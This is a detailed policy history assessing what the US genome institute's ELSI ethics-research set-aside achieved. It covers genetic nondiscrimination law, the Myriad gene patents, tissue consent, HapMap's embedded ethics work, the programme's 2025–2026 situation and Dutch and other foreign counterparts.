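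The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, which President Clinton signed in August 1996, was mainly meant to help people keep their health coverage when they changed jobs. Workplace health insurers could temporarily refuse to cover a new member's "pre-existing condition". Under the Act, genetic information did not count as such a condition unless the person had been diagnosed with the disease, so a woman with a breast cancer mutation but no cancer could join a new employer's plan without losing coverage for breast cancer.

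Dolan and colleagues connect this clause to the 1993 report of the Working Group's insurance task force. The connection is doubtful because the clause singled out genetic information, which the task force had advised against. The recommendations that the Working Group and the National Action Plan on Breast Cancer published in *Science* in October 1995 are a more likely source. They were closer to the clause in time and content, and the health department cited the group's insurance recommendations to Congress in July 1996, just before the bill passed.

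The 1996 law met only part of what the two groups had asked for. It stopped insurers from using genetic information to limit coverage for people in group plans. But according to Pamela DeWeese's Virginia Tech thesis, *The ELSI Research Program and Genetic Nondiscrimination Legislation*, insurers could still turn away or overcharge people who bought their own policies, and raise the price for a whole group because of one member's genes. They could also demand a genetic test and pass on the result.

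Congress had other reasons to act. After the Clinton health plan failed, both parties wanted a smaller insurance bill that they could pass. Breast cancer patients were well organized, and scientists had isolated the first major breast cancer gene in 1994. Several states already restricted insurers' use of genetic information. The ELSI Program probably helped get a clause into a bill that Congress wanted anyway.

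### Thirteen years to a law against genetic discrimination

In 1995, Representative Louise Slaughter introduced a bill against genetic discrimination in health insurance. Congress passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) in 2008. It bars health insurers from using genetic information to decide whom to cover or what to charge, and employers with 15 or more workers from using it in hiring, firing or promotion. The law also limits when insurers and employers may ask for genetic information.

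Defenders of the programme's record cite GINA. Boyer and McEwen write in *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)* that early research on discrimination laid a foundation for the law, and Dolan and colleagues list the law among the field's concrete results. But neither account traces it to a particular study.

DeWeese came closest to testing the link. She summarized six bills from the Congress of 1999 and 2000 with text-analysis software and compared the summaries with the recommendations on insurance and employment that the Working Group and the breast cancer partnership had published in 1995 and 1997. She looked for five provisions: bans on limiting coverage, adjusting prices, disclosing results without consent and demanding genetic information, and a penalty that victims could enforce. Three bills had all five, two had four, and one had only two. DeWeese concluded that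 the recommendations had a substantial impact, though she warned that a match does not prove influence.

The comparison has a bigger problem than she acknowledged. She adapted several of her categories from a study of state and federal laws passed before 1996, so a bill could score well by following an existing state law. Almost any serious bill on the subject would have banned most of these practices, whether or not its drafters had read the recommendations.

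DeWeese also sent questions to people who had worked on the bills, the recommendations or reviews of the ELSI Program. She could reach 39 of them, and 19 replied. Eleven of those had helped draft or review the bills or had taken part in the workshops behind the recommendations, and seven of the 11 believed that the bills included the recommendations. Several respondents, including Francis Collins and members of the institute's staff, were in effect judging their own work. Slaughter's answer is more valuable because she was the bills' most persistent sponsor and had no obvious reason to give others the credit. She said that she had exchanged information about the recommendations in person and that the legislation had adopted them in full.

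The recommendations were not enough to get a bill passed. In 1999 and 2000 the Senate rejected an amendment that would have let victims sue directly, and adopted a weaker one that did not cover employers. In 2001 about 225 of the 435 members of the House co-sponsored Slaughter's next bill, and more than 100 organizations endorsed it, but it did not become law. The Senate passed similar bills with no opposing votes in 2003 and 2005, but the House never voted on them. Business groups opposed the employment rules.

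Then the Democrats won the House in 2006, and Slaughter became chair of the committee that controls how bills reach the floor. In 2008, only one member of Congress voted against GINA. The recommendations, published more than a decade earlier, probably influenced the law's wording, but the election had much more to do with its timing.

GINA does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance, and it does not protect people whose disease has already appeared. The joint recommendations had likewise dealt only with health insurance and jobs. But an ELSI-funded survey had already found more complaints about life insurance than about either of these. Virginia Lapham and colleagues questioned 332 members of genetic support groups in the mid-1990s. DeWeese reports that 25 percent believed an insurer had refused them or a relative life insurance because of a genetic disorder. The figure for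 health insurance was 22 percent, and 13 percent believed they had lost or missed out on a job.

It also protects people with a genetic risk more than people with other risks. In 2000 ERPEG observed that grantees had seldom asked whether this was fair to someone whose poor health prospects came from being born poor or having parents who smoked. The 1993 task force had wanted to protect everybody, sick or well. The Affordable Care Act did roughly that for health insurance from 2014, when most insurers could no longer refuse people or charge them more because of their health. But that law came out of a much larger fight over health care and can be explained without the task force's report.

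### Myriad's gene patents

The biotechnology company Myriad Genetics held patents on BRCA1 and BRCA2, two genes in which certain mutations greatly increase the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. It used the patents to keep other American laboratories from selling tests for those mutations. In June 2013 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that nobody can patent a human gene merely by isolating it from the surrounding DNA. Companies can still patent complementary DNA, a laboratory-made version that omits the stretches a cell does not use to build a protein.

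Patents had been on the Working Group's list of topics since 1989, and the Department of Energy had paid for influential legal work on them by Rebecca Eisenberg of the University of Michigan. But in 2000 ERPEG still found little research on commercial interests. In 2004 the genome institute funded a research centre at Duke University, headed by Robert Cook-Deegan, to study how patents and data sharing affect genomics. According to the ELSI Research Advisors, the centre's first-year award was $949,113, part of it from other agencies.

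The Duke team then wrote case studies on how patents and licences had affected tests for different diseases. The health secretary's advisory committee on genetics used these studies in its 2010 report on gene patents. The committee concluded that laboratories did not need patents as an incentive to develop genetic tests, and that exclusive control of a test could make it harder for patients to get. It wanted an exemption from patent claims for anyone who tested patients, but Congress did not change the law. Dolan and colleagues say the report became part of the evidence for the Supreme Court's decision against Myriad.

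The path from the grant to the studies to an official report that used them is unusually clear. The link to the Court's decision is weaker, because the Court had to decide whether an isolated gene was a product of nature, and its answer did not depend on how patents affected patients. The Duke studies were also less damaging to Myriad than the outcome might suggest. The team compared Myriad's test with tests for inherited colon cancer, which several laboratories sold, and found no obvious extra charge that it could attribute to Myriad's monopoly.

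The American Civil Liberties Union sued on behalf of patients, doctors and scientific societies in 2009, before the committee finished its report. In 2010 the Justice Department broke with the Patent Office's long-standing practice and told an appeals court that isolated genes were not patentable. The Duke research gave officials and campaigners better facts, but the patents would probably have faced the same legal challenge without it.

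### Consent for stored tissue

Hospitals keep large numbers of blood and tissue samples left over from treatment. Scientists had long assumed they could study these samples without asking the patients, as long as they removed the patients' names. In the early 1990s, ELSI researchers began to question this, because DNA can reveal a great deal about a person and their relatives even without a name.

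ELSI money supported nearly every stage of the argument. Robert Weir and colleagues at the University of Iowa examined how researchers were handling consent for stored samples, while Philip Reilly, with money from the Department of Energy, studied privacy in DNA banks. In 1994 the ELSI Program and the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) brought together ethicists, geneticists and pathologists for deliberations that Boyer and McEwen call "sometimes explosive." The resulting recommendations appeared in *JAMA* in December 1995. According to Boyer and McEwen, under these recommendations researchers who wanted to reuse stored samples would have to get new consent from the donors or obtain a waiver.

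Many scientists objected that this would take time and money and delay research that could help patients. But five years later, ERPEG reported that many of the recommendations were becoming standard practice. Researchers now usually ask about future uses when they first collect a sample. A later ELSI-funded study found that most donors were willing to let scientists reuse their samples but wanted to be asked, which may have made the practice easier to accept.

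The ethicists' case also grew stronger as it became much easier to identify an unnamed person by comparing their DNA with other records, and as police began to find suspects through relatives who had used ancestry websites. But when the federal government revised its rules on human research in 2017, it dropped the strictest form of the proposal, which would have required consent for almost all work on stored samples. Scientists can still use many samples without permission if they cannot readily identify the donor, although since 2015 NIH has asked for more than this in the genomic studies it funds.

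The evidence for influence is nevertheless strong here. The researchers raised the problem before most geneticists considered it one, and much of the specific advice they published became ordinary practice. They were also trying to change the behaviour of scientists, many of whom depended on NIH funding and already had to submit their plans to a review board.

### Advice on inherited cancer risk

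By 1994 scientists were close to isolating several genes that greatly increase the risk of breast, ovarian or colon cancer. The ELSI Program invited research on how to offer tests for them, using the approach it had tried with cystic fibrosis. Fifteen teams began meeting as a consortium that year, and five more joined in 1997 and 1998.

Patients who learned they carried a mutation needed to know what to do next, but nobody had good trial evidence. In 1997, members of the consortium published three articles in *JAMA*, one on informed consent for testing and two on follow-up care. A group led by the physician Wylie Burke recommended that women with BRCA1 or BRCA2 mutations start breast cancer screening early. The group made no recommendation for or against removing healthy breasts or ovaries because it still lacked adequate evidence of the benefit.

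The ELSI Research Advisors counted more than 750 citations of the articles by 2005. ERPEG claimed that without the consortium, guidance of this kind would almost certainly not have appeared, "or would not have been as carefully thought through". The second claim is easier to believe. The American Society of Clinical Oncology issued its own statement on genetic testing in 1996, and the start of commercial testing that year would have forced medical societies to say something. But the consortium already had geneticists, doctors, ethicists and social scientists working together, and their advice appeared soon after the tests did.

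The programme took a similar approach to hereditary haemochromatosis, a disorder in which the body absorbs too much iron. In 1997, after researchers had found the gene but before mass testing began, the institute and the CDC held a workshop on whether to test the whole population and what the social consequences might be. Its recommendations helped to shape the design of a five-year study costing more than $30 million, which the ELSI Program sponsored jointly with NIH's heart, lung and blood institute.

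### Whose DNA to sequence

The programme's most direct effect on the genome project came from an unexpected problem. The project's planners had assumed that the reference sequence, the standard version of human DNA that other researchers would use, would combine material from many people. In 1995 it emerged that most of the material ready for sequencing came from one person. Scientists had cut that person's DNA into large fragments and stored copies in bacteria.

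The scientists did not at first see a serious problem, because they had removed the donor's name. Some ELSI specialists disagreed. If anyone identified the donor, the published sequence could expose that person and their relatives to discrimination. Using a single donor also conflicted with the project's claim to be sequencing the genome of humanity.

Staff at the genome institute and the Department of Energy worked with the scientists on a new procedure for recruiting donors and obtaining their consent, and the two agencies issued guidance in 1996. Boyer and McEwen call this the first time that the ELSI Program's expertise contributed directly to the daily work of genome researchers. Some scientists had mixed feelings about the procedure because it arguably slowed them down. They had more reason to appreciate it in 2002, when the biologist Craig Venter was criticized after revealing that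 much of the sequence produced by Celera, a rival company, came from his own DNA.

After the change, about 70 percent of the project's sequence still came from one man. He had volunteered under the new rules, so the reform improved consent more than donor diversity.

The objection almost certainly led to the change in procedure, since it came from people in or around the ELSI Program and the agencies that made the change were paying for the sequencing. The role of the five percent set-aside is less clear, because agency staff did most of the work, not grantees. An institute that employed a few ethicists but had no set-aside might have done the same.

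### Did the research exaggerate the danger?

Some clinical geneticists thought the programme was doing harm by making genetic information seem uniquely frightening. If ELSI researchers kept telling the public that people might lose their insurance after a genetic test, patients might avoid tests that could help them. Critics of this "genetic exceptionalism", the treatment of genetic facts as different in kind from other medical facts, argued that it could create the stigma the researchers were worried about. Dolan and colleagues describe a broader complaint, which its proponents call "ethics hype". On this view, scholars who have to study the implications of a new technology end up speculating about harms, and officials may then make bad policy or turn the public against useful research.

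The research on discrimination partly supports the critics. A 1992 study by Paul Billings and colleagues, which received Department of Energy money, described 41 incidents of possible discrimination in 29 cases. Nearly all concerned insurance or jobs. One man lost a job offer after revealing that he carried a gene for Gaucher disease, although carriers do not normally become ill. But the researchers had appealed for such cases, so the study could not show how common they were. ERPEG noted that other researchers had criticized the study's methods and that it might be cited so often partly because nothing better existed.

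Later surveys reported alarming percentages, but they mostly recorded what people believed had happened to them. In Lapham's survey, 9 percent of respondents had refused a genetic test for fear of discrimination, and about twice as many had kept genetic information from an insurer. The law professor Mark Hall studied state laws on health insurers with an ELSI grant and found almost no well-documented cases of insurers using healthy people's genetic test results, whether or not the state had banned the practice. After ten years of funding, ERPEG still considered the shortage of rigorous studies a serious gap, and acknowledged that there might have been few cases of discrimination.

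Defenders reply that geneticists themselves did much to make genes seem all-powerful. Boyer and McEwen cite the argument that scientists and promoters "hyped" genes as the main explanation for health and disease, and some ELSI scholars found it ironic that geneticists then accused them of exaggeration. The programme had also funded some of the criticism. Its insurance task force argued in 1993 that genetic information did not deserve special treatment, and Hall's results came from a programme grant.

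Speculation can also prove useful. Boyer and McEwen point to early projects on changing the genes that people pass to their children, an idea some considered fanciful in the 1990s. Those projects now inform debates about CRISPR, a tool that makes such changes much easier. The worry that donors of stored tissue could be identified, once considered exaggerated, also became more realistic with time.

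The critics were therefore partly right about discrimination in health insurance, which people feared far more than the evidence warranted. A rare harm can still justify a law, especially if the law keeps the harm from becoming common or reassures people who are avoiding medical care. But researchers funded to look for social problems have a reason to emphasize the ones they find, just as geneticists have a reason to emphasize the benefits of genes.

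### The missing comparison

No study shows what would have happened without the set-aside. This is partly because, as ERPEG explained, many of the grants paid for conceptual work, whose effects are especially hard to measure, and it is often hard to connect one researcher's work with a new policy. The programme also started across the whole country at once, and there was no second American genome project without ethics money to compare it with. Comparing the two agencies would not help much either, because the Department of Energy's smaller share went mostly to different subjects.

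Several of the grant recipients had published on genetics before 1990 and would probably have kept writing about it without the grants. Others would have worked on something else, perhaps with equal benefit to the public. Dolan and colleagues say that before the programme there was almost no literature on the social effects of new technologies, apart from some narrow studies. It is reasonable to credit the grants with much of the literature on genetics that followed, but laws and court rulings also depend on many other causes.

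Most of the people who have assessed the programme had also worked for it or received its grants. They know its history best and could still be right. But the institute, its former staff and its grantees all credit the programme with GINA, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent of one another.

An evaluator could have partly tested the program's effect by comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, since NIH scored every application it fully reviewed and rejected most of them. This comparison would have shown whether the money led to more or better research, but not whether having an ELSI Program made Congress more likely to pass GINA.

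The institute's advisers had not agreed on a measure of success either. A planning paper posted by NHGRI (2006) includes the question of how to measure the success of ELSI research and policy work. In 2005, 15 years after the first grants, the ELSI Research Advisors were still asking whether to count citations in journals, laws or medical guidelines.

### Should the research have to change policy?

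Some grantees thought that funders should not require ELSI programmes to demonstrate a direct impact on science or health policy. Burke, Appelbaum and colleagues (2015) make this argument in *The translational potential of research on the ethical, legal, and social implications*. Burke had been influential herself, as leader of the 1997 group on breast cancer, but she and several co-authors were also defending their own kind of work. Six grants for ELSI research centres supported the article, and the institute expected those centres to turn research into policy.

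The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) of 2008 shows how judgments of the research can depend on when they are made. A reviewer in 2007 would have found more than a decade of research and recommendations on genetic discrimination but no comprehensive federal law. A year later, the same research looked like a success because Congress had acted. Much of the field's work also has little to do with legislation. *Translating “ELSI” into Policy* (Burke, 2014) describes subjects ranging from the responsible conduct of research to the use of genomics in practice. Many useful studies of these subjects have no law to change.

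Strictly requiring results could also distort the research. ERPEG found that the success of the cystic fibrosis and cancer studies had already shifted the programme toward narrow questions with practical answers. A researcher whose next grant depended on an agency adopting their advice would have a reason to avoid giving advice the agency would not welcome.

But the programme had promised more than scholarship. In its review of the first five years, NHGRI stated that the programme's purpose included helping to develop policy recommendations and guidelines. Congress had guaranteed the money by law, so the programme did not have to show results each year to keep its share. If nobody may ask what the research changed, a fixed percentage can continue indefinitely whether or not it is useful.

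Dolan and colleagues agree with Burke's group but want funders to say clearly who is responsible for bringing findings to policymakers. They suggest that the institute should either stop asking ordinary academics to produce policy work or train and support specialists to do it. This is fairer than judging philosophers by whether Congress acts on their work. The institute would still have a basic duty to follow its grants after they end, ask who used the findings, and test whether people learned from its educational projects. It did none of these things reliably in its first decade, and the difficulty of proving influence on Congress was not the reason.

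## 2001 to 2026: ethics researchers inside genome projects, and the questions left out

The ELSI Program most clearly influenced scientists and doctors, and after 2000 the genome institute tried to build on this by placing ethics researchers inside large genome projects. In this embedded research, lawyers, ethicists and social scientists work beside the geneticists during a study, so they can affect its design instead of commenting on the results. But they rely on the geneticists for data and cooperation, and they usually join a project that others have already decided to carry out.

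### The HapMap project

With the reference sequence nearly complete, geneticists turned to the differences between people. Common differences occur at about 10 million points in human DNA. Neighbouring ones tend to pass from parent to child together, in blocks called haplotypes, so scientists can often infer the rest of a block from a single point. The International HapMap Project, which began with a planning meeting in 2001 and grew to include six countries, set out to map these blocks. A scientist looking for genes involved in diabetes could then compare patients with healthy people at about 500,000 points instead of all 10 million.

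The blocks are more common in some ancestral groups than in others, so the project needed DNA from several groups. People could mistake statistical differences between the groups for proof of old beliefs about race. The ELSI Program had already funded research on this problem by the sociologist Troy Duster, who had led the Working Group in 1996. It had also supported the anthropologist Morris Foster, who argued that scientists should consult a community before treating some of its members as representatives of a wider population. In 2000 the programme invited more research on the subject. Boyer and McEwen write in *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)* that the researchers the programme funded were therefore ready to advise when HapMap began.

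The organizers put geneticists and ethics specialists into one planning group and asked it to decide whose DNA to sample and whether to name the populations. Both questions were scientific as well as ethical, so it is hard to tell how much the ethics specialists influenced each decision. But they were present when decisions were made, which the grantees of the early 1990s seldom were.

Most of the common blocks occur in every population, so samples from any one would have captured much of the variation, but the planners chose several populations to make the map useful to more people. They began with 270 samples: 90 from Yoruba people in Ibadan, Nigeria, 90 from Utah residents of northern and western European descent, 45 from Han Chinese in Beijing and 45 from Japanese in Tokyo. They included no American Indian tribes at first, mainly because genetic research on a tribe's history could contradict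 its own account of its origins or weaken its claims to land.

The planners decided to publish the names of the populations and give the communities some say in the wording. Keeping the names secret would have given donors a false sense of protection, because anyone could have guessed them from the institutions collecting the blood. The ethics researchers pressed for precision, so the Nigerian samples were labeled "Yoruba in Ibadan, Nigeria" instead of "African". The project published formal guidelines on these labels, which Boyer and McEwen credit with reducing, though not ending, the careless use of geography as a synonym for race.

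The Human Pangenome Reference Consortium is building a reference from many people's genomes. Its July 2026 paper, *HPRC2*, describes the ELSI work embedded in the project. The researchers tried to choose samples by measuring genetic variation instead of using racial or national categories as a proxy. They keep each sample's original label and combine samples into larger groups only when a scientific question requires it. They call DNA that resembles the European samples "European-like" because genetic similarity does not establish anyone's identity.

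HapMap's ethics researchers also insisted that the project consult each community as well as ask every donor for consent. Boyer and McEwen consider this perhaps the researchers' main contribution. They admit that the consultations took a lot of time, slowed the project and frustrated some of its geneticists, but do not say how long the delay was. The 1000 Genomes Project, which followed a few years later, used a shorter process adapted to each location. Its planners probably thought that consultation was worth keeping but that the original process was too slow to repeat in full.

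The consultations delayed the project, but they revealed communities' concerns early enough for it to respond to some of them. According to NHGRI, the project also promised to send each community quarterly reports on who was using its samples and for what, along with newsletters in its own language. Boyer and McEwen add that the consultations helped protect HapMap from charges of "biopiracy" and "helicopter science", in which researchers arrive, collect blood and leave. Such charges had damaged an earlier effort, the Human Genome Diversity Project. This protection mostly benefited the scientists, and critics of embedded research worry about ethics researchers providing this kind of service.

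### The research centres and their trainees

In 2004 the institute began funding Centers of Excellence in ELSI Research, which had to bring several disciplines together, train new researchers and turn findings into policy. A prominent genome scientist had proposed the idea at a planning meeting in 1998, so at least some geneticists wanted more contact with the field by then. The institute funded 11 full centres for between four and ten years each, with roughly 10 to 25 investigators per centre.

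Two members of the institute's staff evaluated the centres as the programme was closing. Their paper, *Analysis of the Impact of NHGRI’s Centers for Excellence in ELSI Research* (Anstice and Kaufman, 2024), compared the centres with 81 ordinary ELSI research grants awarded between 2004 and 2024.

| Average per award | Centres | Ordinary grants |
|---|---|---|
| Key personnel | 15.9 | 6.6 |
| Different fields of study | 8.1 | 5.6 |
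| Publications | 47 | 11 |

The publication averages are the totals, 518 for the centres and 912 for the ordinary grants, divided by the number of awards. They are a poor measure of value for money, because the poster does not compare costs and the newest grants had not had time to produce many publications. The centres brought together more fields, but mostly because they were bigger. They had about 2.4 times as many key people as an ordinary grant and only 1.4 times as many fields.

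The evaluators also tracked 152 people who had trained at the centres. About 24 percent later won NIH funding for ELSI research, and another 34 percent went into related work. From 2007 to 2024 the institute made 37 individual awards to help ELSI researchers start their careers. Centre trainees received 43 percent of them, and people training at universities that had previously hosted a centre received 22 percent. Centre trainees who won these awards later had more success applying for research grants than other winners did, though both groups published about 4.4 papers a year.

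These figures don't show that the centres made anyone a better researcher, since the centres may have attracted the strongest applicants. Anstice and Kaufman acknowledge that NIH did not require evaluation while the programme was running, that work across disciplines is hard to measure, and that their numbers miss nuances. Their main evidence on the goal of changing policy is a count of 114 mentions of the centres' publications in policy documents, which doesn't show whether any policy changed as a result.

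The centres also concentrated the field in a few places. Every university with an institute grant to train groups of ELSI researchers was a current or former centre site. In 2024 NHGRI planned a new kind of award limited to organizations that had received less than $30 million a year from NIH. This limit would have excluded the largest research universities. Applicants would have to include community representatives on their research teams.

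### Ethics researchers in the clinic

As sequencing became cheaper, doctors began reading most or all of a patient's genes instead of testing one or two. A doctor looking for the cause of a child's seizures might discover that the child had a high risk of cancer as an adult. Geneticists did not know whether to report such secondary findings, especially to patients who had not asked for them.

The ELSI Program funded a group of studies on this question. In 2011 another part of the institute launched the Clinical Sequencing Exploratory Research Consortium, which required an ELSI component at every site, and the two groups soon merged. Some of the ethics researchers could now observe patients receiving real results, whereas earlier studies often had to ask people how they thought they would react.

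The ethics researchers and the doctors sometimes disagreed about secondary findings. Boyer and McEwen report that some doctors thought their ELSI colleagues were too cautious and were again treating genetic information as uniquely dangerous. Some argued that they had a duty to report anything of possible medical importance, even to patients who did not want to know. The consortium eventually reached "a 'truce' of sorts". Boyer and McEwen credit its research with several important revisions to the American College of Medical Genetics' recommendations on secondary findings, which the College had originally issued without this research.

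The consortium's successor, established in 2017, had to involve patients and other affected groups but no longer had to include a component specifically on ELSI. The five percent minimum could not prevent this change because it guarantees money for ethics proposals but does not require any genome project to include an ethics researcher. The institute still includes ethics work in genomics research elsewhere. In May 2026 Hutter, its acting director, described a consortium exploring machine-learning tools that would predict how harmful genetic variants cause disease. The consortium is also expected to address the ethical and social implications of using these tools in medicine.

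### Do embedded critics become helpers?

Some critics say embedded researchers become "handmaidens of the science". According to Dolan and colleagues, commentators have argued that ELSI researchers, who share funding with the science they study, can only translate and mediate for it, and end up manufacturing public acceptance. Scholars in the field have also complained of time pressure and unequal power in their collaborations with scientists.

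Karabin, Adsit-Morris and colleagues (2024) tested this worry on one case in *A conjunctural analysis of the origins of ‘embedded ELSI’*. They studied documents and interviewed people involved in the programme. Some interviewees traced embedded research to the large study of haemochromatosis, the iron disorder, whereas Boyer and McEwen call HapMap the first deliberate attempt at full integration. The two accounts differ mostly over definitions, since the haemochromatosis study was a medical trial with an ethics component, while HapMap involved ethics researchers in planning the whole project.

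In its 1998 request for proposals for the haemochromatosis study, NIH specified the ethics questions, method and timing before choosing a research team. The ethics researchers were to ask whether patients found genetic screening acceptable, whether they had experienced discrimination or stigma, and how the results affected them and their families. This design focused on people who were screened and left out those who might have refused. Karabin and colleagues conclude that the embedded researchers could not effectively question whether screening, or the study itself, should go ahead.

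Even so, medical bodies later recommended against screening the general population, partly because of unresolved concerns about cost, insurance and the psychological effects of the results. Karabin and colleagues accept that the ethics research informed this advice, but the medical evidence was also inconclusive, and that alone might have stopped screening. The embedded surveys found that most people accepted screening and reported no discrimination, and the study's scientists took this as support for using more genetics in medicine. The case therefore shows that embedding narrowed the questions researchers asked, but not that it determined the medical bodies' advice.

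Defenders of embedded research reply that outsiders usually arrive too late. An article criticizing HapMap's population labels could have appeared only after the project had chosen them, when thousands of researchers might already have been using them. Boyer and McEwen add that working together taught both sides each other's professional language and built trust. Boyer and McEwen helped run these projects, so they have an interest in calling them successful, but the labels and community consultations are public facts that do not depend on their judgment.

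Karabin and colleagues don't want to abolish embedded research either, but they ask funders to define what it should achieve and to let people with different perspectives judge the results. Their article comes from a larger project comparing ethics work in genomics, neuroscience and AI. Sandra Lee and Mildred Cho co-wrote both this article and, with Dolan, the 2022 history, so the two works are not fully independent assessments.

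The set-aside still pays mainly for projects that researchers design themselves, so embedding threatens independence less than it would if it had replaced outside research. Embedded studies may be more important than the small sum the set-aside spends on them suggests, because a genome project can also pay for ethics work from its own budget. Still, a scholar who wants to question a project from outside can apply for a grant without first persuading its scientists to cooperate.

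### Studying consequences without steering research

The philosopher Philip Kitcher criticised the programme more broadly for studying the consequences of genome research without steering it. Ruth Hubbard and Elijah Wald had made a similar point in 1993, complaining that the programme's first list of topics left out the question of whether the genome project deserved so much money.

HapMap is a partial answer to Kitcher, because ethics researchers helped decide whose DNA the project used and how scientists described it. But they were advising on how to build the map, and did not decide whether mapping genetic variation was a better use of public money than, for instance, studying how poverty and pollution cause disease. An independent scholar could argue that the institute had its priorities wrong, and could even get an ELSI grant to do so, but the institute would not have to respond.

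It isn't clear that ethics researchers should have had more control, because they had no more standing than the old Working Group to speak for the public. But Watson does not seem to have meant the programme to challenge the project's direction. *Grand Challenges in Global Health*, an article on the ethics programme of another large scientific effort, quotes him as saying in 1996 that ELSI "kept us from being attacked".

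The institute's plans have also influenced which consequences the programme studies. In 2000, reviewers found a lack of research on what greater knowledge of genetics would mean for society in general. Dolan and colleagues suggest the cause may be the institute's focus on bringing genomics into medicine, which requires thousands of volunteers, willing doctors and patients who accept the technology. Research that helps with this is easy to justify, while research on other social effects may get lower priority. Dolan and colleagues had not carried out a new review, but they suspect one would find many projects meant to recruit the public to genomics, and gaps in areas critical of the science.

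An older allegation supports this. Lori Andrews, who resigned as chair of the Working Group, wrote that in one funding round all but one of the ELSI projects concerned the two genes that Francis Collins's own laboratory was studying. Karabin and colleagues repeat her claim without giving the number of grants. Those genes may have raised urgent questions for patients at the time, but if Andrews was right, the director's scientific interests would still have determined most of that round's research.

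In 2005 the institute's advisers still worried that too narrow a range of people was asking the questions, as the reviewers had complained in 2000. The centres widened that range somewhat. Of the 165 key people whose fields Anstice and Kaufman identified, 35 had trained in medicine and 26 in law. But only six were economists and two were political scientists, which is surprisingly few for centres that were supposed to influence policy.

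A guaranteed budget for the ethics of genetics can also distort bioethics as a whole. Dolan and colleagues cite an argument by Fabi and Goldberg that funders' preference for genetics and other new technologies disproportionately harms people of colour, because it does not always reflect the needs of all parts of society. More diverse hiring within the ELSI Program would not fully answer this objection, because the five percent is available only for questions connected with genomics, however important other questions are.

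### The American programme in 2025 and 2026

The institute has started the kind of review that Dolan and colleagues wanted. According to NHGRI's *Genomics and Society Working Group Annual Report to Council* (2026), staff have examined more than 600 awards made over 35 years, including their topics, methods and study populations. In September 2025 the programme's advisers discussed how to ensure the analysis identified neglected subjects, and which journals might publish it. No published version had been found by early December 2026.

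The grants have continued. In May 2026 the institute presented a plan to renew its main invitation for ELSI research with only minor changes. NHGRI's *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research (Clinical Trial Optional)* (2026) covers the conduct of genomic research, its use in health care, people's values and beliefs about genomics, and the role of organizations and wider systems. Large projects could run for up to five years and exploratory ones for up to three. Legal, economic and ethical analysis would remain eligible alongside surveys and interviews. But the subject is still the impact of "advances" in genomics, so the invitation does not directly cover whether a particular advance is worth pursuing.

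This continuity stands out because the institute has been withdrawing other invitations for research on specific topics. In *Inside Extramural*, a feature on NIH's website, Hutter described the change in the summer of 2026 as part of an NIH-wide effort to simplify funding. The law required money for ELSI proposals, which gave staff a strong reason to keep a separate invitation for them, even though the law did not require one.

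The same article reports that the institute increasingly pays for a whole grant at the start instead of year by year, partly because it has fewer people to manage grants. A four-year grant costing $400,000 a year would then take $1.6 million from the first year's budget instead of $400,000. With the same budget, the institute could start fewer ELSI projects and still meet its five percent minimum, at least until the older grants paid in yearly instalments end.

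The minimum has not protected the staff who help people find and use the research. The institute has lost its communications staff and cannot update its website, and the programme's advisers reported in May 2026 that it might not keep a website of its own. They suggested that the programme reach researchers through professional societies, "office hours" and journal articles. These may work for scholars who already know the field, but are less likely to reach a legislator or a patient group. The loss also worsens an old weakness in getting findings to policymakers, which the institute's advisers had once counted on such staff to do.

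The advisers were also worried about politics. At their January 2026 meeting, they asked NIH to define its terms so that researchers could align their work with the administration's priorities. Without clear guidance, they said, universities were inconsistent in how they handled subjects such as health disparities, the differences in health between social groups. They wanted help for trainees looking for jobs that did not depend on federal money, and asked whether the institute's advisory council would get any new members. They considered it "imperative" for NHGRI to tell researchers that it still valued ELSI work and had money for it.

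The official position on ancestry has become more restrictive. In 2020 the institute predicted in its strategic plan that people of diverse ancestry would benefit equitably from genomics. In 2026 Hutter wrote that NIH recognized the value of studying a broad range of people, but that a study focusing on particular populations must justify that focus scientifically and show that it is directly relevant to the health outcomes being studied. Many good studies could meet that test, but a historian asking how genetics has affected a community's view of itself might find it harder. The law, however, reserves money for ethical issues without requiring a medical benefit.

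The administration's proposed 2027 budget would cut the genome institute by about 6.5 percent, compared with almost 14 percent for NIH as a whole, according to figures Hutter presented. It would also abolish the NIH institute for minority health and health disparities, leaving researchers in that field one less place to apply for funding. If Congress agreed, the genome institute could legally pass its cut on to the ELSI Program.

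## 2000 to 2025: programmes abroad and in other sciences that copied the share

The American case alone cannot show whether a percentage works, because the genome institute had both a legal minimum and a permanent budget. Other countries tried different combinations. From about 2000, several governments starting genome programmes also funded research on the social consequences. In Europe this work is usually called ELSA, for ethical, legal and social aspects, rather than "implications" as in the American name. Some funders copied the fixed share, while others set a different rule or none.

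| Programme | Share | Base | Who controlled the money | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US genome institute | 3 percent, then at least 5 by law | In practice, grants to outside researchers | The genome institute | Since 1990 |
| Netherlands | 4 percent, then 5 | National genomics budget | The national genomics funder | About 2002 to 2013 |
| Norway, ELSA programme | Its own budget | None | The national research council | 2002 to 2014 |
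| Norway, science programmes | 2 to 5 percent | Biotechnology and nanotechnology programmes | The national research council | From about 2014 |
| Canada | No fixed share, but a compulsory part of large applied projects | None | Genome Canada and the project teams | Programme since 2000 |
| Britain, genomics network | Its own budget | None | The social science research council | 2002 to 2012 |
| European Union | No fixed share | None | The European Commission | From 1994, under a new name from 2013 |

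### The Dutch share

The Netherlands came closest to copying the American model. In 2001 its cabinet committed 416 million guilders (about €189 million) to five years of genomics research. Dolan and colleagues report that the government earmarked 4 percent of this for studying ethical, legal and social questions, which would be about €7.6 million.

The Tweede Kamer's *Kennisinfrastructuur Genomics* (2001), a set of written questions from the Dutch lower house of parliament with the cabinet's answers, shows that one party believed 40 million guilders was available for public discussion of ethical and other issues. The cabinet replied that it did not yet know the amount and that a new steering body would propose one. Eight weeks later, in *Toepassing van genetica in de gezondheidszorg*, the health minister, Borst-Eilers (2002), put funding for communication and for social and ethical research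 at €22.7 million, or 12 percent of the total. The usual figure of 4 percent may cover only the research. Either way, the share came from an administrative plan that ministers had to approve, and no law protected it.

The cabinet was also vague about what the research was for. The Christian Democrats asked whether anyone would use the findings to judge if a genomics project was desirable before it began. The cabinet said it could not predict how the research would affect science or business, though it expected an effect on the debate about new applications. The steering body would have a purely advisory council of about five people on social questions.

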